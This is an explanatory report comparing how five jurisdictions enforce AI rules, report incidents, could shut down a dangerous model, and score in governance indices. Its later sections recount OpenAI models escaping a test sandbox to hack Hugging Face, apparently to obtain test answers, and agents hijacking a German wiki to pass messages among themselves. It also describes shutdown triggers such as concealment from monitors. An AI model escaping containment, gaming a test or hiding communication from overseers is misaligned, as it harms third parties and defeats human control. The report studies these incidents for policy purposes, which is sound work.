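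European privacy regulators have gone further than the AI Office. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities have together fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and rejects the regulators' authority, so collecting the money is difficult.

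### An American order that lasted a year

The FTC mostly pursues false claims about AI. In 2025, for example, it ordered Workado to stop claiming without evidence that its AI-text detector was 98% accurate. Independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general content. The FTC's case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, tested whether the agency could act against more than false advertising.

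Rytr offered a tool for writing customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing claims the user had never made. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had violated Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, by giving others the means to deceive shoppers. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two.

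Rytr settled without admitting the allegations, so no court ruled on them. The final order, issued that December, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, but imposed no fine. The two Republican commissioners objected that the tool had legitimate uses and that the complaint did not show Rytr itself had deceived anyone.

The Rytr order lasted about a year. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC was to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December 2025 the Commission, by then without any Democrats, set it aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation. That view is defensible, since many general writing tools can also produce a fake review. But the facts had not changed, and companies deciding how much to spend on compliance will have noticed that an order can be set aside after an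 election.

The FTC still pursues AI cases. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. The following month, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. The inquiry was probably only part of the reason, since bereaved parents were suing the company and lawmakers were threatening to regulate it.

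State attorneys general have been more aggressive. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws.

The largest state action so far concerns ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has decided these claims yet, but the lawsuits could cost OpenAI much more than a fine under California's frontier AI law. They also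 let the states demand internal documents, which may show what OpenAI knew about the risks.

### China's campaigns and a case about Ultraman

China has by far the largest enforcement numbers. In April 2025, the internet regulator, the CAC, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and acted against 3,700 accounts. Its targets included apps that undressed people in photographs, as well as chatbots that had not gone through the filing procedure.

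These totals combine very different cases. "Dealing with" a product can mean removing it from an app store or making its owner fix a fault, and a tiny program inside a messaging app counts as much as a chatbot with millions of users. The totals show that the CAC can act on a large scale, but not how often it treats large companies harshly. The CAC also publicly names the services it accepts for filing but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate.

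Local offices handle smaller cases. In 2024, officials in a district of Chongqing summoned a company that was offering ChatGPT through its own website without a security assessment or filing, and ordered it to stop.

Chinese courts also apply the generative AI rules. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. The plaintiff held exclusive rights to the character in China. The defendant ran a website that let paying members generate pictures with another company's model. When the plaintiff requested a picture of Ultraman, the site produced one that closely resembled the original. The plaintiff asked for 300,000 yuan in damages and the removal of the character from the training data.

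The court found that the website's operator had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character Ultraman under China's Copyright Law. It then used the 2023 generative AI measures to decide whether the operator had taken reasonable care. The operator had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court therefore found it at fault, ordered it to block normal prompts from producing Ultraman, and awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order changes to the training data because the operator had not trained the model.

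The remedy was modest, but the ruling was important because a private company had persuaded a court to treat regulatory duties as a standard of care, without waiting for the CAC to act. Later that year, a Hangzhou court similarly held a platform partly responsible when its users trained and shared add-on models that produced images of Ultraman. It awarded 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the judgment that December. Both sums are small for a large company, but the rulings give every company running a Chinese image generator some reason to filter famous characters.

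WeChat, Douyin and Weibo also introduced labels for AI-generated posts when China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Users can still remove the labels or fail to declare that their posts are AI-generated, so a low share of unlabelled fakes would be stronger evidence of success than the introduction of labelling features.

### How South Korea dealt with DeepSeek

South Korea's AI Basic Act has produced little enforcement because of its grace period. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission has more enforcement experience. In 2021, it fined the maker of Lee Luda about 103 million won for training the chatbot on private messages without proper consent. In 2023, it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, under $3,000, for failing to report a data leak on time.

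The commission's inspection of DeepSeek had a larger effect. The Chinese company launched its app in South Korea in January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English but not Korean. The commission asked how the app handled personal data, and DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the commission's advice, but existing users could keep using the app.

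In April, the commission published its findings under the Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent and without disclosing the transfers. It had also sent users' prompts to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the app's interface, but the commission found no need to transfer the prompts. It told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, publish a proper Korean policy and appoint a local representative.

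DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April. It also added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. New downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after the suspension. The case would not appear in a count of fines, but it changed how a major AI developer handled people's data. The outcome depended on DeepSeek wanting to stay in the South Korean market, and the commission had no power over other dangers the model might pose.

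### Japan's requests and warnings

Japan relies even more on requests. In June 2023, its privacy commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent and told it to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. The commission said it might take further action if necessary, but imposed no penalty.

Under the AI Promotion Act, a more senior official can now make such requests. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, were creating sexualised images of real people without their consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the minister responsible for AI said that all options were open if it did not. X announced restrictions on such images the same week, but Japan's request was only part of the reason, since California had opened an investigation and officials in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were also pressing the company.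 The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok later that month under the Digital Services Act.

Japanese police use the criminal code, which is more than a century old and does not mention AI. In April 2025, they used it to arrest four people accused of selling posters of AI-generated obscene images.

### What the Global Index found about implementation

The second Global Index on Responsible AI, published in 2026, found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases in which a country had an active AI framework, such as a law, strategy or guideline. In the Global South the figure was 45%. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* that it hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence for the index on a common list of topics, such as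 transparency, children's rights and workers' protection. The experts gathered more than 68,000 data points covering November 2023 to September 2025.

A case is one topic in one country, so a country with frameworks on ten topics contributes ten cases. The 55% figure therefore does not mean that 55% of countries enforce their AI laws. On gender equality, for example, 55 countries had a framework and 24 of them (44%) showed evidence of implementing it.

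Implementation also covers much more than enforcement. Researchers looked for concrete steps such as a new institution, a budget, a monitoring system or a public consultation. A government that funded a training programme could count as implementing its strategy without inspecting a single company, while a regulator that worked quietly might leave no evidence for researchers to find. The true rate of implementation could be higher or lower than 55%, depending on which error is more common, but the rate of enforcement is probably lower.

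The finding still shows that nearly half of these commitments had no visible follow-through, even by a generous standard. But the data barely cover the newest laws. They end before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect and before the EU's AI Office could fine model providers, and they include only the first month after Japan's law took full effect.

### Why do enforcement counts mislead?

A count limited to AI laws would miss most of the cases above. The Italian fine on Luka, the Massachusetts settlement and the inspection of DeepSeek were all based on laws that are not specific to AI. Counting every case under such laws would include too much, because any privacy fine on a company that uses software could become an AI case.

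Companies that comply with a rule also produce no enforcement cases to count. Suppose one country has 1,000 companies that break a rule and fines 50 of them, while another has five offenders and fines two. The first country issues 25 times as many fines, but the second has far fewer offenders and fines 40% of them, compared with 5% in the first. An analyst who saw only the number of fines would wrongly conclude that the first country enforces the rule better. A count of zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean that companies obey the rule, that nobody checks, or that the rule has only just taken effect.

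Official counts of violations can be far too low, as New York City's law on hiring tools shows. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city's consumer department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about the first two years. When it reviewed 32 companies, it found one apparent violation. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the same companies, published in December 2025, found at least 17. Few applicants complained, probably because few knew that employers had used a tool to assess them, and callers who tried to complain often reached the wrong office. Checking a random sample of companies every year would cost the city little and reveal more violations than waiting for complaints.

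## What could each government do in an AI emergency?

An AI system that breaks into computers can do its damage in days, too fast for an investigation or lawsuit that takes months. Suppose an American company sells access to a frontier model around the world, and agents running on the company's own servers start breaking into the networks of hospitals and delivery companies in all five economies without being told to. The European Commission could tell the company to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. China could block the service. South Korea could fine the company about $20,000, and Japan could publicise its failure to cooperate. The company's engineers and probably most of its servers are in the United States, but no federal law there was written for taking a dangerous model offline.

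### Whom must the company tell, and how soon?

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a company whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office promptly about any serious incident. The Act sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

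The threshold for reporting an incident is less clear. An incident that forces a hospital to turn patients away would probably qualify, but a delivery company's loss of a copy of its customer list might not. The Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a "serious incident", but the law firm Freshfields points out that the draft covers only high-risk systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

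Two incidents from 2026 show the effect of this uncertainty. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. OpenAI did report the second incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI delayed. Outside researchers had discovered the wiki takeover, and a reporting duty does little good if the developer doesn't notice what its agents are doing.

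California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. But Arnold and Llerena (2026) show in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the agents in the scenario steal data without hurting anyone, the company could argue that it has nothing to report in either state.

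California may pass its reports to the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, so the public may learn nothing from them.

The Asian deadlines are shorter, but they apply mainly to the organisations under attack. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a larger incident and most other network operators four hours. South Korean online services have 24 hours to report an intrusion. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of high-performance AI to monitor and respond to safety incidents, but sets no deadline for reporting them. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no reporting duty, though privacy law requires companies to report certain data breaches within about three to five days.

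A hacked hospital can report an intruder, but it may not know which AI model the intruder runs on. Usually only the developer can connect attacks in Lyon, Osaka and Chicago to one model. Requiring victims to report quickly is therefore a poor substitute for requiring the developer to report.

### Who can demand information or order a shutdown?

The Commission can require the provider's documents and any additional information it needs to judge compliance, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can then request that the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This step suits a dispute over documents better than an attack in progress, but it is optional,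 so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

In the United States, the FBI can investigate the break-ins as crimes and obtain warrants for the company's records, but the main federal hacking law requires intent, and nobody in the scenario meant to attack a hospital. The FTC can demand documents if it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. Neither agency can order the company to take the model offline on its own authority, so the government would have to ask a judge for an injunction or persuade the company to act. A responsible company would probably shut the agents down before anyone asked, but one that disputes its responsibility or thinks a shutdown would ruin it might not.

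China's internet regulator, the CAC, can suspend a domestic AI service that breaks its rules and have a foreign one blocked. South Korea's science ministry can demand records from a developer it suspects of neglecting its safety duties and order it to stop the violation, but the AI Basic Act does not clearly let the ministry withdraw a model. Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters can ask companies to cooperate but cannot compel them.

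In the table, a dagger (†) marks a general emergency power that no government is known to have used against an AI model.

| Government | Developer's duty to report | Who can demand information | Who can restrict the model | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | To the AI Office without undue delay; within 5 days for a cyber breach under the Code | Commission | Commission, by requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
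| United States (federal) | None | FBI and FTC, under general laws | Courts, by injunction; the president, over communications facilities in war or threat of war† | Contempt of court, if a judge has issued an order |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | Nobody under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation of the reporting duty |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Attorney general | Nobody under the RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
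| China | 1 to 4 hours for network operators in China; nothing specific to models | CAC and police | CAC, by suspending or blocking a service; the State Council, by restricting networks in an area† | Fines, blocking and, in serious cases, frozen assets |
| South Korea | No deadline in the AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Science ministry, by ordering an end to violations or asking networks to cut connections† | Up to 30 million won |
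| Japan | None under the AI law | AI Strategy Headquarters, by request | Nobody under the AI law; police and armed forces, by disabling attacking servers† | Publicity |

The general powers are poorly suited to the scenario. The American power comes from the Communications Act of 1934. A president who used it to close an AI company's data centre would face an immediate lawsuit over whether the centre was a communications facility. Japan's power comes from a 2025 cyber defence law that the government is phasing in by 2027. Japanese police would be very reluctant to use it to disable a well-known company's server in Texas when they could contact the company instead.

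### How far can a government reach a foreign developer?

Market access gives the EU most of its power over American developers. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). South Korea also requires foreign companies to appoint a local representative if they are large enough or have enough Korean users. A representative gives officials someone to question and a place to serve an order, but cannot switch off a model that runs in another country.

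Withdrawal from the European market would end European customers' access to the model, but the agents on the company's American servers could continue attacking a hospital in Lyon. To stop them, the Commission needs the company to act in the United States. The size of the European market gives a large company good reason to do so, but it matters less to a company with few European customers, as European privacy regulators have found with Clearview AI.

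China has less leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because neither offers its models in mainland China, so the CAC has no approval to withdraw. It could have internet companies block traffic from either company's servers, but an agent that attacks through hijacked computers elsewhere would get around the block.

A government can also act against a data centre on its own territory, for instance by sending police with a warrant. This works if the agents are running there. If they are running elsewhere, or if the company can move the work to another country, closing the local centre mainly hurts local customers. The United States is in by far the strongest position physically, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and keep a large part of it at home. But it has one of the weakest legal powers to order an American model stopped.

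If the developer is Chinese, the Chinese government could order it to stop, while the US government could ban its products from the American market, as the Commerce Department did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024.

None of these powers works well against a model with open weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, there is no central server to switch off, and the developer may not know who has copies. The Commission could have the developer take down its download page, and cloud companies could refuse to host the model, but anyone with suitable computers could keep running it. Police would have to find each dangerous operator separately. Governments can do more to prepare for such a model by testing it early and helping hospitals and banks fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

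### What happened after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face?

Governments faced a smaller version of the scenario in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*.

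Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It had already reported the breach to law enforcement when it announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source on 21 July. For days, police had a complaint about a hack but did not know that it came from an American laboratory, which shows the problem with relying on victims' reports.

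It is unclear what OpenAI told the US government. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not say when, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

California's emergency services office decided that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing so on 10 August, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is probably too strong, because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Arnold and Llerena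 think the company would have a better defence in arguing that the incident did not increase catastrophic risk, as the law requires for a report, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. Either way, other developers now know that the office does not expect a report on such an incident.

The European Commission responded with formal questions. It asked whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin, and in November it asked whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, it may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. OpenAI can reply that the model chiefly responsible was a research prototype it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already public, also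 took part, so the exemption for unreleased models may not fully protect the company.

OpenAI made the most immediate changes itself. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, tightened controls on its research infrastructure even though this slowed its work, and brought in outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had better security. No government is known to have ordered these steps. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

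Arnold and Llerena recommend that developers report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even when nobody has been harmed, including in models they use only internally. They argue that a state should not require proof of deception or increased risk before it asks for a report, since it needs the report to find out. A broad duty could overwhelm a small office with trivial cases, so they would let companies combine minor events in periodic reports and send urgent notices only for the worst. The burden on companies seems reasonable given the information gained, particularly as present state laws require little more in a report than a date and a short summary.

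### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The breach did not inspire the bill, since the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

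The bill would cover any company that offers others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would require these companies to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. The companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

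The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and if necessary to shut its system down, after determining that one of these had occurred:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
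- the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check its compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, and a request the Secretary did not answer within five days would be treated as denied.

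Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, 25 days of disobedience could cost a year's AI revenue. That is a far stronger deterrent than the maximum fine for failing to report under either state law.

The bill might still not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because its definition of an incident excludes adversarial and other structured testing. OpenAI could argue that its models were taking a test, and the department could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment and attacked a company that had not agreed to take part. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system reaches computers outside the test.

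In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what they shut off and when this is justified. Lieu's bill answers the first question by naming the Secretary. The objection is much stronger on when a shutdown is justified. AI agents often do things their users did not intend, and a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder could arguably meet the last trigger. The proportionality requirement should prevent a national shutdown in that case, but a narrower definition would be safer.

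Shutdown orders also worry businesses that depend on AI. If a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, turning it off could put patients in danger. The bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, along with the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. It does not explicitly require the Secretary to consider these things before issuing an emergency order.

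The bill also gives the Secretary a great deal of power. The same official would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the first appeal. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could use such an order to punish it, and the company would lose customers long before a court ruled. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few days would reduce this danger without delaying an urgent shutdown.

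Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even if it passes, the bill will do little about open weights, because it probably would not cover a developer that publishes a model for download without also offering it as a service.

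## How do international indices rank the five, and do the rankings hold up?

Several organisations have tried to give governments a single score for how well they handle AI, and their rankings differ widely. China came first of 40 countries in one index in 2025 and 42nd of 135 in another in 2026. The United States ranks anywhere from first to 27th. Most of the disagreement comes from what each index measures and how its makers combine the results, rather than from disputes about the facts.

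### How a composite index works

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. Its makers first choose the indicators, such as whether a country has an AI law or how many data centres it has. They convert each one to a common scale, usually 0 to 100, because a law and a number of buildings cannot be added directly. They then give each indicator a weight and add up the results:

Index score = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

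Here s is the country's score on an indicator, w is that indicator's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

The conversion to a common scale can change a country's score even when nothing in the country has changed. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, start from this formula for quantities:

Score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average of all countries) ÷ standard deviation

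When an index scores countries by how many standard deviations they are from the average, a country's score can change just because other countries join. Suppose a country has 200 data centres, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 100. The country is one standard deviation above the average and scores 75. If many smaller countries then join, so that the average falls to 50 and the standard deviation to 75, the same country is two standard deviations above the average and scores 100 without having built anything. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring each country against fixed upper and lower limits.

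The weights matter even more. Imagine an index with two indicators, innovation and safety:

| | Innovation | Safety | Score at 50% each | Score with safety at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 66 |
| Country B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 69 |

Country A leads when safety and the other measure count equally, but Country B overtakes it once the weight on safety passes about 55%. The choice of weights depends on how much the index's makers value safety, so no set of weights is factually correct.

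Adding up scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A government that runs many AI training courses can score as well as one that can order a dangerous model off the market, although the courses would not help in an emergency.

### What do the main indices measure?

The AGILE Index, made in Beijing, has 43 indicators in four equally weighted pillars: how developed a country's AI is, the environment for governing it, the instruments of governance (such as laws and strategies), and how effective the governance is. Its guiding principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* that too little governance lets AI harm society and too much stifles innovation.

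The total score does not measure this match. A country with 90 for development and 30 for instruments has the same average as one with 60 for both, although the principle favours the second. Zeng and colleagues deal with mismatches separately by sorting countries into four types. The United States and China are "All-round Leaders". South Korea and France are "Governance Overachievers", with stronger governance than AI development, and Ireland and Israel are "Governance Shortfallers". These types are more useful than the ranking for studying the gap between capability and governance.

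The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, rates how prepared 195 governments are to use AI in public services, the economy and society. Only part of the index concerns control of AI. According to Nasha Niva's *Worst in Europe. Belarus among outsiders in the global AI ranking*, the 2025 edition groups 69 indicators into six pillars, including one for oversight and one, called policy capacity, for the state's ability to influence how AI develops. The other pillars include infrastructure and the spread of AI through industry.

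South Korea scored 96 for policy capacity in Oxford Insights' index, more than the United States, but fell five places overall to eighth, according to The Asia Business Daily. Oxford Insights changed its method that year, so the fall does not show that South Korean policy got worse.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is based on human rights. It gives 60% of the score to AI policy, 30% to "enabling conditions" such as the rule of law and data protection, and 10% to the role of civil society. It then deducts up to 10% if a government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass biometric surveillance.

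The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) also takes a rights-based approach. It rates 80 countries on how closely their AI policies and practices follow democratic values, and puts Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top.

The 2026 study of middle powers by Schwab and colleagues gives Japan a composite score of 7.73 and South Korea 7.36. The score combines population, GDP and investment with results from other indices, including the Center's and Oxford Insights'. It therefore measures a country's weight in AI more than how well it governs, and the 0.37 difference is no reason to think Japan's rules are better.

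### How the five compare

*Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) gives the Asian countries' ranks in that index, and Context.ph (2026) gives the top three. A dash means the table gives no result, though the index may have one.

| Index | United States | China | EU members | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE 2024 (14 countries) | 1st | 2nd | Germany 5th, France 8th | not covered | 7th |
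| AGILE 2025 (40 countries) | 2nd | 1st | Germany in top tier | – | – |
| Government AI Readiness 2025 (195) | 1st | 6th | France 3rd | 8th | 14th |
| AI and Democratic Values 2025 (80) | – | – | Netherlands in leading group | leading group | leading group |
| Responsible AI 2026 (135) | 27th | 42nd | Italy 2nd, France 4th, Germany 6th | 37th | 24th |

The United States and China do best in indices that count the size of the AI industry. In AGILE, a quarter of the score comes from indicators such as patents, supercomputers and private investment. The Global Index on Responsible AI has no such indicators, and both countries rank much lower there.

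South Korea and Japan change order between the indices for a similar reason. South Korea is six places ahead of Japan on readiness but thirteen behind on responsible AI, where it scores 13 out of 100 for civil society's role, compared with Japan's 48. South Korea's position varies even between two indices built on rights and democracy, from the leading group in one to 37th in the other.

None of the indices in the table scores the EU as a whole. AGILE gives every member state full marks for having a general AI law because the AI Act applies there. Adams and colleagues credit members with the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law on 10 of their 17 policy indicators, but look for implementation only at national level. Members' ranks therefore range from second (Italy) to 35th (Croatia, barely ahead of South Korea), although the AI Act binds every member.

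Scoring member states separately leaves out the Commission's AI Office. The Office belongs to no member state, so its questions to OpenAI would not raise any country's implementation score. Schwab et al. and Prabhakar et al. treat the EU as a single jurisdiction, which captures the AI Office's work but hides differences in enforcement between member states.

### Why did China overtake the United States in AGILE?

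In 2024 the United States led the AGILE index with 72.3 points to China's 68.5, but a year later China ranked first. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, citing Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order as an example. They credit China with more stable policies.

The index's own arithmetic makes this explanation look incomplete. AGILE averages the indicators within each of 17 dimensions, then the dimensions within each pillar, then the four pillars. An indicator's weight therefore depends on how many others share its dimension and pillar:

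| What AGILE measures | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents (more incidents lower the score) | 12.5% |
| Whether the country has an AI governance body | 3.6% |
| All three indicators on AI legislation together | 3.6% |
| Whether it has a general AI law, in force or in draft | 1.2% |

A country with a general AI law in force gets 100 points on that indicator, and one with only a draft gets 50. Dropping from 100 to 50 would lower the United States' overall score by 0.6 points. Even losing every point for legislation would lower it by only 3.6, slightly less than its lead in 2024. China may have gained points at the same time, but other changes probably contributed too. Between the two editions, Zeng and colleagues added 26 countries and several indicators, which changed the averages they score every country against.

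The method is also unclear about the United States. According to the explanation of the ranking, the country lost points because it no longer had a comprehensive measure and was drafting a new one, but the appendix uses it as an example of a country that gets the full 100 for having a comprehensive law in force.

The weight on incidents is harder to defend. Recorded incidents count for about ten times as much as a general AI law, and the United States had 27% of those recorded in 2024. It has many AI companies and users, so it will have many incidents, but it also has journalists, courts and researchers who expose them. A country that suppressed such reports would improve its score. Zeng and colleagues partly correct for size by also comparing incidents with GDP, but this does not correct for secrecy.

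AGILE's measure of effectiveness has a similar weakness. It covers public understanding of AI, trust in it, the inclusion of women and older people, open models, and research on governance, but has no indicators for investigations, penalties or products withdrawn from sale. China had the highest effectiveness score of the 14 countries in 2024, at 82, and surveys show that people there trust AI more than people in the United States or France do. Trust may reflect good governance, but people can also trust a product because they have not been told about its faults.

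### Why does China come 42nd in the other index?

China's AI policies contribute little to its rank in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The table breaks down the four countries' scores, with France for comparison. The multipliers are calculated from the published scores.

| Country | AI policy (60%) | Civil society (10%) | Enabling conditions (30%) | Before penalty | Multiplier | Final score |
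|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 72.8 | 57.7 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 0.93 | 70.3 |
| Japan | 48.7 | 47.6 | 80.1 | 58.0 | 0.96 | 55.7 |
| United States | 51.1 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 0.93 | 53.3 |
| South Korea | 42.5 | 12.7 | 76.5 | 49.7 | 0.96 | 47.7 |
| China | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 0.90 | 43.6 |

On AI policy alone, China scores almost as high as the United States and higher than Japan and South Korea. It also scores highest of these four on trust and safety, one of the index's five themes. Before the penalty, China is 8.9 points behind the United States, and 7.3 of those points come from enabling conditions, which include democracy, the rule of law and access to public information.

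China's low score reflects a real lack of protection for people, since someone wrongly refused a benefit by a government system needs an independent court and the right to see how officials decided. But these conditions have little bearing on whether a government can stop a company from releasing a dangerous chatbot, which China's internet regulator can do more easily than any American agency.

The penalty for a government's own misuse of AI has problems too. Adams and colleagues record at most one case in each category, such as social scoring or AI weapons, so a small local trial counts as much as a nationwide surveillance system. The multiplier never falls below 0.90. They acknowledge that open countries may be penalized more because their misuse is easier to discover. The penalty moved the Netherlands from first to fifth of 135 countries.

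### Do indices favour their makers' countries?

A Beijing-based team produces AGILE with funding from Chinese national and city science programmes, so its ranking of China first invites suspicion. But the same team ranked the United States first in 2024. Another Chinese index, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), a project based at Fudan University in Shanghai, also ranked the United States first, with China second, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

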